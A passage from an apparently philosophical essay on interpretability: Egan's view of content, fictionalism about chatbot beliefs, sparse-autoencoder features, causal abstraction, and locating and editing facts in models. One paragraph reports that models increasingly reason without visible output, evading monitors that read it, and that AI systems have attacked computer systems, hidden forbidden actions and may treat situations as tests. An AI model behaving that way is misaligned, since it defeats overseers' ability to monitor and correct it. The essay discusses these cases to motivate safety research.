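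But researchers can also use experiments to choose between glosses. If the heads tracked recipients and not repetition, the model would handle the sentence about John's mother differently. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, uses this kind of difference to defend realism. He accepts Egan's standard that content is part of the theory only if changing the content would change the system itself and something other than the scientist's convenience determines the content. He argues that Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition meets both conditions, because what the system can distinguish and decode limits what its states can represent. He requires only that the content be precise enough to explain the behaviour, not that it be the only correct one.

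Egan could say that such experiments improve the theory proper by showing what a state correlates with and what it does. The two sides would then agree about every experiment but still disagree about whether "represents" names those facts or only summarises them, and about whether anything favours one interpretation when no test can distinguish it from its rivals.

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that content comes in much earlier, when scientists identify vehicles. Neuroscientists look for a signal that correlates with what they think it represents, then revise their ideas about the signal and its content together. Mace and Roskies doubt that Egan can be a realist about vehicles while treating the content that helped scientists find them as a gloss. They expect her view to turn into either realism about both or pragmatism about both. Shagrir, in *On Egan’s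 Conception of Computation*, raises a similar worry that if content helps to identify which computation a system performs, the computation is partly a gloss too.

In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that the variable scientists manipulate in an experiment, such as the angle of an edge, is not yet content. The causal relation between that variable and the neural signal is part of her theory proper. She says a provisional content can help scientists discover a structure, but it isn't essential to the structure and they may revise it later. She adds that scientists want theories that still apply in environments where the original gloss wouldn't.

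The GPT-2 circuit supports Egan's reply. Researchers found the circuit by thinking about grammar, but they can now describe it in terms of repeated tokens. Nobody can yet give such a description for most claims about what a language model believes. When a probe classifies a statement as false and a researcher reports a belief, "belief" is a placeholder for a mechanism that remains largely unknown. Egan's account permits this use, but it can't guarantee that researchers will find a single mechanism.

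Egan has also become less committed to mathematical content. In slides from a 2018 talk, she wrote that a system's states "literally" represent the inputs and outputs of the function it computes. In the 2026 precis, she sees little point in asking whether neural structures *really* represent particular vectors. This leaves her a realist mainly about the causal organisation.

### Belief as make-believe

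Egan distinguishes her view from fictionalism because her vehicles can cause things, unlike fictional objects. The philosopher Adam Toon defends fictionalism about the mind in *Mind as Metaphor* (2023). He argues that we describe people as if they had something like sentences inside their heads, projecting public language onto an imagined inner world.

Toon, in *Fictionalism and the folk*, bases his account of how the pretence works on Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. Someone who says that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot pretends that Italy is a boot in order to say something true about where Crotone is. Similarly, someone who says "John wants to go to Madrid" pretends that John contains an inner state with that content in order to claim that he is in some condition that makes this pretence appropriate. That claim can be true, and it supports predictions, for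 example that John may board a plane or, if he is afraid of flying, take a ferry and a train.

Behaviourists tried to replace sentences about mental states with lists of what a person would do, and failed because the lists never end. Toon replies that some metaphors have no literal paraphrase. "Angry" clouds may have nothing in common except that it is natural to call them angry, but people can still use the word to point out a storm.

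On this view, "believes" keeps its literal meaning, which requires the right inner organisation. Block's lookup table therefore doesn't literally believe anything, however well we can predict its replies by attributing beliefs to it. Toon can leave open whether people literally have beliefs. He thinks ordinary speakers don't care, since they find it silly to ask whether John's belief about planes is to the left of his desire to visit Madrid. In Mölder's (2023) interview with him, *Inner World as a Useful Fiction*, Toon compares this to asking which shoulder someone has a chip on.

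An obvious objection is that people who talk about beliefs don't feel as if they are pretending. Toon replies that speakers often don't notice familiar metaphors. A second objection is that beliefs and desires seem to cause things, as when John's desire makes him spend his savings. Toon compares this to saying that the angry clouds made Ruth fetch her umbrella. The clouds were in some state that makes "angry" appropriate, and that state caused her to fetch the umbrella. This preserves the causal explanation but gives very little information about the cause, which researchers studying a model want to understand.

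Toon thinks the most serious objection to fictionalism may be that it is incoherent. Pretending is a mental state, so a fictionalist seems to need real mental states to explain why mental states are fictions. He replies that this objection assumes what is in dispute, which is that only beliefs and intentions could explain what people do when they pretend. He returns to the problem in *Fictionalism and intentionality*.

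### Chatbots as fictional characters

Several philosophers apply fictionalism to chatbots. Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) is mainly about what a chatbot's words mean. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) summarises his account as saying that people treat the chatbot as a fictional character who can make assertions, and that they do this to learn about the real system. Someone who holds this view can still believe that people have real mental states, and so avoid the charge of incoherence. On Toon's view, by contrast, belief talk is a pretence for both people and chatbots, and it works to the extent that their behaviour fits.

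*Chatting with Bots* objects that fictionalism ignores the difference between an advanced chatbot and a calculator, since people could also pretend that a calculator asserts that 2 + 3 = 5. A fictionalist can answer that the usefulness of the pretence depends on the object. Pretending that a calculator has opinions adds nothing to knowing that it does sums, while treating a chatbot as someone who believes it is writing code for Linux helps us predict many of its later choices. This explains why one pretence is more useful than the other but leaves open why a chatbot behaves so much like a person with beliefs.

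*Fictionalism about Personas* proposes that a language model generates characters and that psychological terms apply to those characters. It argues that realists can't explain how training would give a model the character's mental states. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) similarly say that a model learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They compare the Assistant to a character in a story and recommend reasoning about its psychology much as one would about a person's. Dung and Thormann (2026) point out that describing a model as role-playing lets researchers use psychological words without attributing beliefs to the model itself.

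Keeling and Street start from similar facts about characters and conclude that the characters have minds. An experiment that shows only how well belief talk predicts a chatbot's replies can't settle this disagreement, since both sides expect belief talk to predict them well. *Fictionalism about Personas* does draw a practical conclusion from fictionalism, that researchers should distinguish properties of the model from properties of the characters it generates. An internal state that tracks what the Assistant would say is true may not track what the model would use when writing a different character.

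A chatbot can have real effects on its users even if its feelings are fictional. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) argues that treating those feelings as fictional doesn't resolve worries about users who become emotionally dependent on chatbots or vulnerable to exploitation by them.

### Kelly's missing level

If psychological words describe the characters, researchers still need a way to describe the model that generates them. Kelly argues that the available descriptions each miss a level in Marr's scheme for describing any system that processes information. Marr asked what problem the system solves, what representations and procedures it uses to solve it, and how its hardware carries them out. For a language model, the problem is predicting the next token, and engineers know how the chips do the arithmetic. The procedures in between are much less clear. Kelly compares calling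 a model a pattern matcher to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain the river's course.

Describing models as **sequence predictors** explains why they do worse on rare tasks, but not what structures training produces. One such structure is the induction head, which appears quite suddenly during training. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. Describing models as **circuits** accounts for particular behaviours, such as choosing "Mary", but Kelly objects that a complete parts list isn't a theory of an engine. Describing them as **quasi-minds** fits the way they reason and plan, but makes it hard to explain why an ability can vanish when someone rewords the task.

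Kelly wants a "middle-level theory" to connect these descriptions. It would have to explain why predicting text produces such rich internal structure, how small mechanisms combine into general behaviour, how internal representations contribute to outputs, and why some abilities emerge abruptly. Kelly doesn't claim to have this theory, but proposes classing language models as "large-scale representational compression systems". They compress the concepts and relations that language expresses, as well as the text itself, and reconstruct them when they produce an answer.

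This compression keeps patterns but loses the links between particular claims and their evidence. A model can write "according to the 2011 census" because such phrases often accompany population figures, even if it did not consult the census. Kelly therefore calls such models' outputs "epistemically ambiguous artifacts", meaning that they look like knowledge claims but lack the usual grounding.

Kelly means "compression" literally, so this isn't a gloss view. But saying that a model compresses *concepts* attributes content to its states, and Egan would ask which part of that description is needed to explain the computation. The proposal is also very general. It gives a reason to expect structure inside a model, but it doesn't predict which heads matter for "Mary", as the circuit account does. The claim about evidence also fits a model working from its weights alone better than it fits an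 assistant that opens the census page and copies the figure.

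## Are features found in the model or produced by the method?

Egan can treat content as a gloss because she takes the vehicles that carry it to be real. In the GPT-2 circuit that chooses "Mary", the vehicles are attention heads, which nobody doubts exist because engineers designed them. Researchers usually have no such definite components to start from, so they search a model's activations for features, most often with a sparse autoencoder. The list they get depends on both the model and how they set up the search. If an equally reasonable set-up would give a different list, then "the model has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge" is partly a statement about the search.

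### More directions than dimensions

Most of these searches rely on the linear representation hypothesis, which Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, describe as the claim that the intermediate layers of language models store features linearly. In symbols, an activation vector is a sum

$$x = \sum_i f_i d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. The idea is older than today's language models. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported linear structure in vectors for single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" famously lands near "queen".

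A layer with $d$ numbers has at most $d$ directions at right angles to each other, but a language model seems to represent many more properties than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues developed in 2022, the network uses more than $d$ directions, some of which overlap.

For example, a layer with two numbers can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Suppose each feature, when present, has strength 1. If only one is present, projecting the activation vector onto each direction gives 1 for that feature and −0.5 for the other two, so a rule that ignores negative values identifies it correctly. If two are present, the values are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the same rule still identifies the right two, though the signal is weaker. If all three are present, the vectors cancel and both numbers in the layer are zero. So superposition works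 only if few features are present at once.

Garg and colleagues separate two claims that people often treat as one: that features are *embedded* linearly, as in the sum above, and that a later step can also *read* them linearly. Suppose there are $m$ possible features and at most $k$ are present at a time. If the later step can use any method, a layer needs only about $k\log(m/k)$ neurons, ignoring constants. If the later step can use only weighted sums, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that the layer needs at least about $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log(m/k)$, and that about $k^2\log m$ is enough. Doubling $k$ therefore roughly doubles the number of neurons needed in the first case and nearly quadruples it in the second. But because $m$ appears only inside a logarithm, a layer can store exponentially more features than it has neurons even with linear reading. This proves that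 superposition is possible, but not that trained models use it.

*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) questions whether a model's internal state is only a sum of features. Most computer programs contain data structures far more complex than an unordered collection of items, and neural networks may too. For example, a picture of a red circle and a blue square contains the same four features as a picture of a blue circle and a red square. If the model only added up directions for colours and shapes, it couldn't tell the pictures apart.

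### Six entries or nine

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions from recorded activations. Its first half computes the strengths, and its second half uses them to rebuild the activation vector:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts $W$, $b$, $c$ and the directions $d_i$ to minimise the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ plus the sparsity penalty $\lambda \sum_i f_i$. Each direction normally has length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. Researchers choose $\lambda$ and the number of entries in the dictionary. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest entries for each token, so researchers choose $k$ instead of $\lambda$.

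Lewis Smith, who was working on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind at the time, gives an example in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) of how the size of the dictionary could mislead. He imagines a model that represents coloured shapes using one feature for colour (red, blue or green) and one for shape (circle, triangle or square). A dictionary with six entries, three for the colours and three for the shapes, would describe this model correctly. But a larger dictionary might have nine entries, one for each combination, such as red circle or blue square.

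The sparsity penalty makes this worse. Suppose the six directions are at right angles, and the model encodes a red circle as red plus circle, each at strength 1. Both dictionaries can reproduce this perfectly. The dictionary with six entries uses two of them, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. The dictionary with nine uses one entry, which points halfway between "red" and "circle", at strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours the memorised combinations if there is room for them, although the model in this example has no such units. With four attributes of ten values each, the true description needs 40 entries and the memorised one needs 10,000, but the memorised one has half the penalty.

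Combinations are not necessarily artefacts. A model that has to tell the two pictures of circles and squares apart may well need a state for *red circle*. Both dictionaries fit the activations for single shapes equally well, so researchers would have to test how the model uses those activations. They could change only the "red" part of the activation for a red circle to "blue" and check whether the model then treats it like any other blue circle.

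Smith also mentions Leo Gao of OpenAI's point that, in the extreme case, a wide enough dictionary could have a separate entry for every data point. Smith compares such a dictionary to the number system in a Borges story, where a man with perfect memory gives every number its own name and can't see that this defeats the purpose of numbers.

### The weak and the strong hypothesis

The claim that networks represent features as directions is ambiguous. Smith's weak hypothesis is that *some or many* features are directions, and his strong hypothesis is that *all or nearly all* of them are. He thinks the evidence now supports the weak hypothesis well. Finding more examples adds little support for the strong one, because a researcher searching for directions would find them even if the model also contained other kinds of features.

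Researchers who use sparse autoencoders often also assume that each direction has one meaning a person could understand in isolation. Smith points out that this could be false even if every feature were a direction. Many programs repeat a step and count the repetitions, and the counter matters to the program without corresponding to anything in its input or output. If a language model had such a counter, a researcher who looked only at the texts that activated it would probably label it uninterpretable.

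Smith argues that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network, a phrase he adapts from Wittgenstein. He studied how small language models match verbs to subjects across a relative clause, as in "The keys that the man lost...". In the circuit that does this, some features represented whether the noun was singular or plural. But many of them seemed to have a narrower role when he looked at the texts across the whole dataset that activated them most strongly. He argues that a label based on those texts doesn't give the feature's meaning in the circuit, and that a feature need not have the same meaning everywhere in the model.

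If he is right, researchers should look at what a feature affects as well as what activates it. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary result that a feature's downstream connections predict whether changing it will steer the model. Two features with the same label could then have very different effects, which a catalogue of labels would not show.

Some knowledge may have no feature at all, because it may be tacit in Dennett's sense. Smith's example is the chess program AlphaZero, which often chooses a move after searching through a large tree of possible continuations. The program "knows" that the move is better than another, but no single state may represent the reason. This matters most for the AI safety strategy of listing all of a model's features and checking that none is dangerous. If a model can pursue a goal without having a feature for it, even a complete list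 could miss that goal. Smith accepts that a feature search can show that something worrying *is* present.

### Running the search again

If a model has one true set of features, different searches should converge on it as the method improves. In a reply to a reader of his essay, Smith wrote that he knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. Researchers have since tested it in several ways.

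Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether a dictionary could be both complete and made of indivisible parts. To test completeness, they inserted entries from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. Some entries improved the smaller autoencoder's performance, which shows that its dictionary was missing information they carried. Others could replace existing entries that did much the same job.

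Using the larger dictionary doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions in another autoencoder's dictionary and found that many were combinations of simpler ones. An entry for "Einstein", for instance, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This resembles the memorised red circle, but the parallel isn't exact, because there have been many famous German scientists and a model that can talk about Einstein needs something more specific than those three parts. The experiment shows that the entry has parts, but not that the model always uses them separately. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the size of the dictionary to suit the task, or looking for the true units by some other method.

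In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random numbers from which training started. Autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on one of the MLPs in Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their features between runs. They found similar instability in other layers and in two other models.

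Someone who believes in a true set of features could say that the model has more of them than the dictionary can hold, so each run finds a different sample. If each run picked 131,000 features at random from a true set of size $M$, two runs would share a fraction $131{,}000/M$, and an overlap of 30% would put $M$ at about 440,000. If so, dictionaries should overlap more as they grow, until they agree completely. Leask and colleagues' results make that doubtful, because larger dictionaries also contain new combinations of features that smaller ones had already found.

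Stability wouldn't prove much either, because a stable feature may just reflect a consistent bias in the method. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with the older kind of sparsity penalty were more stable than those that keep the $k$ strongest entries. Principal component analysis is even more stable, since it always gives the same factors for the same data, yet Gould complained that psychologists had mistaken such a factor for a thing. Instability is still a reason to doubt that the model itself uses a feature.

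A comparison with chance is more informative. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues first built artificial data from features they had chosen themselves. Their autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 9% of the features, so good reconstruction was a poor guide to whether the method had found the right units. They then turned to real language models and compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had constrained either the directions or the pattern of activity to random values. The results were close:

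| Test | Ordinary autoencoders | Random baselines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How well people or models could interpret the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting labels from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the model's behaviour in a chosen way | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These numbers weaken a common defence of autoencoders, that the features must be real because their labels make sense and edits to them work. Restricted versions that could not fully learn the model's directions did almost as well on both tests, so the tests can't distinguish a dictionary of the model's own units from a much more arbitrary one. This doesn't show that features are noise, because the random versions still learned something from training the parts that researchers had left free.

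A feature can also be a real part of the model and have the wrong label. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), by Ma and colleagues, tested features that were more active on reasoning than on ordinary text, which researchers often take as a sign that they represent reasoning. Ma and colleagues inserted a few words associated with each feature into text that contained no reasoning. This activated between roughly half and nine-tenths of the features, depending on the model and dataset. For the rest, they had a language model look for ordinary text that activated the feature and reasoning that didn't. No feature they examined passed the tests. Many apparently responded to words such as those people use when they work through a problem. Those words and reasoning normally occur together, so a list of strongly activating texts could not have shown which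 of the two a feature responded to.

The dictionary also leaves out some of what is in the activations. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when researchers replaced a layer's activations with a reconstruction from the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a mechanism through several layers would mean inserting several autoencoders, which could worsen the predictions further. A dictionary that omits this much may still contain many real features, but it can't support the claim that those features are all the model contains.

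Agreement between *different* models would be better evidence for natural units, since one model's training is less likely to explain it. Here too, though, chance is a plausible explanation. Gröger and colleagues estimated chance agreement by shuffling the inputs so that they no longer matched. Correcting for it removed much of the similarity behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The remaining agreement was mostly about which inputs are close neighbours, not about overall geometry.

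### Maps that can find anything

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to search for directions without specifying in advance what those directions should represent. They can also start with an algorithm and test whether the model carries it out. For the sentence about John, Mary and the milk, the algorithm might have one variable for the repeated name and output the other name. The researchers then need a map that translates the model's activations into values of that variable and back.

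To test the map, researchers run the model on two texts. They take the value of the variable from the second text, insert it into the run on the first and check the model's output. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts across many pairs of texts, they conclude that the model implements the algorithm. This relation is called *causal abstraction*, and the test seems to provide the kind of causal evidence that a realist about representation should want.

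The result of the test depends on which maps are allowed. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be mapped onto any algorithm if the map can be any function. The reason is roughly that different texts produce different activations, so a sufficiently complicated map can assign each activation whatever value the algorithm needs and, on the way back, choose an activation that happens to produce the right answer. They also found maps that passed the test 100% of the time on language models with random weights, which can't do the task with the two names.

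The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued similarly in 1988 that an ordinary physical object could count as running any program if we were free enough in how we interpreted it. The result for language models is more troubling in one way, because the maps pass an intervention test, which researchers had hoped would rule out empty interpretations.

Researchers can avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps. This is reasonable because a network's next step usually begins with weighted sums, and because a linear map can fail, which makes its success informative. The Othello results are convincing partly because a weighted sum was enough once Nanda and colleagues had found the right labels. But the restriction assumes that models encode information linearly, which may not always be true. Researchers have found small networks that arrange their inputs in circles and lattices. The dilemma in the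 paper's title is that researchers who allow only linear maps may miss some of what a model does, but without that restriction they have no agreed limit on how complex a map can be.

Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than the data itself. This test suggests a partial solution, provided that the map counts as part of the description. A codebook with an entry for every text would then fail, even if it did well on interventions. Researchers can also train the same kind of map on a network with random weights, as Li and colleagues did with their nonlinear probes, and trust the original map only if the new one does much worse. Neither test sets an exact limit on how complicated a map may be.

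### Neurons as natural units

All these problems arise because researchers have to choose the units. But the model contains one kind of unit that nobody has to infer. Each MLP computes weighted sums, called neurons, and applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Rotating the neurons' values before applying the function would change the result, so the network's arithmetic distinguishes neurons from other directions in the same space.

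Researchers had turned to autoencoders because individual neurons seemed too hard to interpret. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short explanations of the 307,000 neurons in a GPT-2 model. According to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. Superposition offered an explanation, since a network with too few neurons might use the same one for several unrelated things.

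Nick Cammarata, who started that OpenAI project and now works at the AI startup Goodfire, has changed his mind and now argues that researchers misread the original evidence. He makes the case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay he calls a working hypothesis. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found the best-known example of superposition, in which a car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to spread across several unrelated dog neurons. They thought later neurons could recover the car feature from this combination. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination, and that he knows of no second published circuit of the same kind.

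His main experiment was on the last layer of InceptionV1, where he had once found almost no neurons he could interpret. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He then found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also varied the network's size by a factor of 300. The smaller versions used broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car, and the larger versions divided these into specific cars. If superposition were at work, he would have expected the smaller versions to combine unrelated things in the same neuron instead.

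Cammarata's preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related functions. He doesn't yet understand 2–4%. He attributes many of the odd cases to what he calls *recursive generalization*. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things at random.

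If this is right, it is the best case yet that some features are found rather than produced, because the units come from the network and the training history explains their responses. But deciding that a neuron has "one main job" still takes judgment. Cammarata says the percentage depends on how much weak activity one counts and on what one considers a single thing. The disjunction problem applies here too, since the neuron could mean *do it yourself* and respond to "iy" only as a leftover, or it could mean either. Its history helps explain the overlap, but we would have to know what later layers do with the signal to say which description is better.

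The evidence also concerns only neurons. The coordinates of the vector that passes from one layer to the next have no comparable special status. Even if a model's neurons each respond to a single feature, the model could still represent more features in that vector than the vector has dimensions. Ruling out one explanation for polysemantic neurons therefore doesn't refute superposition elsewhere. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* makes this distinction in its title.

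The essay drew enthusiastic reactions and some sharp criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists three critical replies, including one from Chris Potts of Stanford University, who said the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Potts isn't a sceptic about the field, having argued in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that neural networks should be much easier to understand than many natural systems, since people built them and can inspect everything in them.

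Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that the essay would give the public an unrealistic idea of the field. He estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right if they measure different things. A person may recognise what activates a neuron and have almost no idea how thousands of neurons together produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that researchers don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter, and says that some readers have taken his claims too far. In a third reply, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata and his colleagues plan to publish technical results on recent language models, which will let others check the percentages.

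### Two laboratories change their priorities

Nanda's own team had already stopped treating a complete account of the model as its main aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that they had moved over the previous year from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to working directly on specific safety problems. In a talk about the decision, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommended measuring progress on tasks whose results researchers can check on today's models. Researchers can then judge a feature's usefulness by whether it helps with such a task more than a simpler method does, without first deciding whether it is one of the model's true units.

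Anthropic followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's interpretability team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now puts more work into research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and into describing models at other levels of abstraction.

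Neither change is evidence that complete decomposition is impossible. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Models have become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning (Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at it than earlier Claude models), so people who monitor them by reading their output may miss more. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators have to work out why. Lindsey notes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. An investigator needs a reliable way to tell, for example, whether the model took a target to be real or part of a test, and can look for one without listing everything else the model represents.

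## Are facts stored in places?

An investigator who asks whether a model believed its target was real assumes she can study this one belief apart from everything else the model has learned. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that this assumption makes no sense for some neural networks. They were writing about people, and thought that if human memory works like those networks, people have no beliefs.

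### The argument from separable beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues use the term *propositional modularity* for a set of common-sense assumptions about beliefs. One is that a person can gain or lose beliefs one at a time. In one of their examples, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and nothing else. Another assumption is that one belief can influence a person's thinking while another has no effect. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to infer that the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about which one did.

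They then trained a small network, with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, to judge 16 statements such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It also gave the right answer for "Cats have legs", which was not in its training set. They trained a second network on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks' weights differed in many places, and no identifiable part of the second network corresponded to the extra statement. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

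1. Common sense holds that beliefs are separable states, each with its own meaning and its own effects.
2. In a network of this kind, each weight helps to encode many statements and each statement depends on many weights, so the network has no such states.
3. If networks of this kind are the best account of human memory, then nothing in us fits the common-sense description of a belief.
4. In that case there are no beliefs, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off.

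The conclusion is conditional, and they took no position on whether human memory works this way. Language models are neural networks, so in their case the argument depends mainly on whether the second premise is true.

One reply is that a belief might be a pattern of activation. Ramsey and colleagues answered that beliefs last for years and activations don't. A *disposition* to produce the pattern does last, but they saw no way to say that one disposition was operating and another wasn't when the same weights underlie both. Interpretationists can instead reject the first premise.

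Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, largely grants the first premise, although she doubts that beliefs are gained or lost strictly one at a time, since someone who forgets that he unplugged the phone also forgets that he unplugged something. She objects that a state can be separate at one level of description without being separate at the level below. For example, geneticists treat the gene for sickle cell anaemia as a distinct unit that causes the disease, though the chemical structures that make it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry. She also cites a simple network by Forster and Saidel in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it is spread over many weights.

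A smaller example shows how this is possible. Suppose a unit has two weights, $w = (2, 1)$, and its output is the sum of each weight multiplied by the matching input. We read a positive output as "true" and a negative one as "false". A question about dogs has the inputs $(1, 1)$ and a question about fish has the inputs $(1, -1)$, so the outputs are 3 and 1. If we change the weights to $(1, 2)$, the output for dogs is still 3, but the output for fish is −1. Both weights have changed and both contribute to both answers, but only the answer about fish is different.

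Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding a hidden separable code in networks like theirs would seriously undermine their argument, but they thought their critics had to show that such a code was likely. Much of the research on facts in language models amounts to a search for one.

### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

The best-known attempt is by Meng and colleagues, who developed a pair of methods in 2022 for finding a fact in a GPT-style model and changing it. The first method, causal tracing, uses three kinds of run. Researchers give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", check that it predicts "Seattle", and save every activation. Next they repeat the run but add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. Then they repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring one saved activation, at one layer and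 one token, and measure

$$P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

If restoring an activation brings back much of the probability of "Seattle", that activation carried information the model needed.

The effect was strongest in two regions. One was the late layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model is about to answer there. The other was the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where MLPs were responsible for most of the effect. Meng and colleagues proposed that these MLPs work like a key-value memory. In their account, the vector at the last token of "Space Needle" acts as a key, and the MLP returns a value that includes the building's location. Attention then carries the location to the end of the prompt.

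Their second method, rank-one model editing (ROME), changes the memory. The last step of an MLP multiplies a key $k$ by a matrix of weights $W$ to give a value $v = Wk$. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, researchers average the keys that the model produces for "Eiffel Tower" in several contexts and call the result $k^*$. They search for a value $v^*$ that makes the model answer "Rome". They then replace $W$ with

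$$\hat{W} = W + (v^* - Wk^*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k^*}$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and helps to keep the edit from disturbing them. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k^*$ gives exactly $v^*$. In the simplest case, where $C$ is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1, any other key $k$ receives a fraction $k^* \cdot k$ of the change. A paraphrase that produces a key with a similarity of 0.9 gets 90% of the change, and a key at right angles to $k^*$ gets none.

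The edits usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left other facts unchanged. This is evidence for the kind of separable code that Ramsey and colleagues thought there was no reason to expect. However, the separable item isn't a spot in the network. In GPT-2 XL, one of the models that Meng and colleagues edited, $W$ has about ten million entries, and a single edit slightly changes nearly all of them.

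If a layer did work exactly like this, the question about Clouseau would also make sense. Suppose $W$ were just a sum of associations, $W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}$. Its response to a key $k$ would be $\sum_i v_i (k_i \cdot k)$, so an association whose key was orthogonal to $k$ would contribute nothing, and we could call it idle. Real keys overlap, so in a language model the difference between an active fact and an idle one would be a matter of degree.

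### What tracing and editing leave out

Causal tracing finds activations that matter, and ROME changes weights. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that tracing results gave almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. Edits worked about as well in layers where tracing had found little as in layers where it had located the fact.

So a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was before. Since later layers use what earlier ones have added, an edit at many different points could override the original answer. The result doesn't show that facts have no location, because the same fact might depend on several layers that do similar work, and tracing one layer at a time would then find only part of it.

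In 2024 Niu and colleagues criticised the "knowledge neuron" thesis, which says that a model recalls facts through MLP weights that work like a key-value memory. They found that methods used to edit facts could also change grammatical behaviour, such as agreement between words, so these methods are not specific to facts. The edits also often failed to carry over to synonyms or to the reverse of the edited statement. They concluded that the weights hold complex patterns that don't amount to knowledge, and that an explanation of how models state facts must include attention and the way layers work together. The grammar finding is weaker evidence against the thesis than the failed edits, because a memory could hold facts and grammatical patterns in the same way.

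Models can also fail to reverse facts they learn in training. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented statements of the form "A is B", such as that a certain person was the composer of a certain piece of music. When asked who had composed the piece, the models were no more likely to give the right name than a random one. The researchers called this the *reversal curse*. GPT-4 showed a similar gap for real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. However, the models could easily reverse a statement when it was in the prompt.

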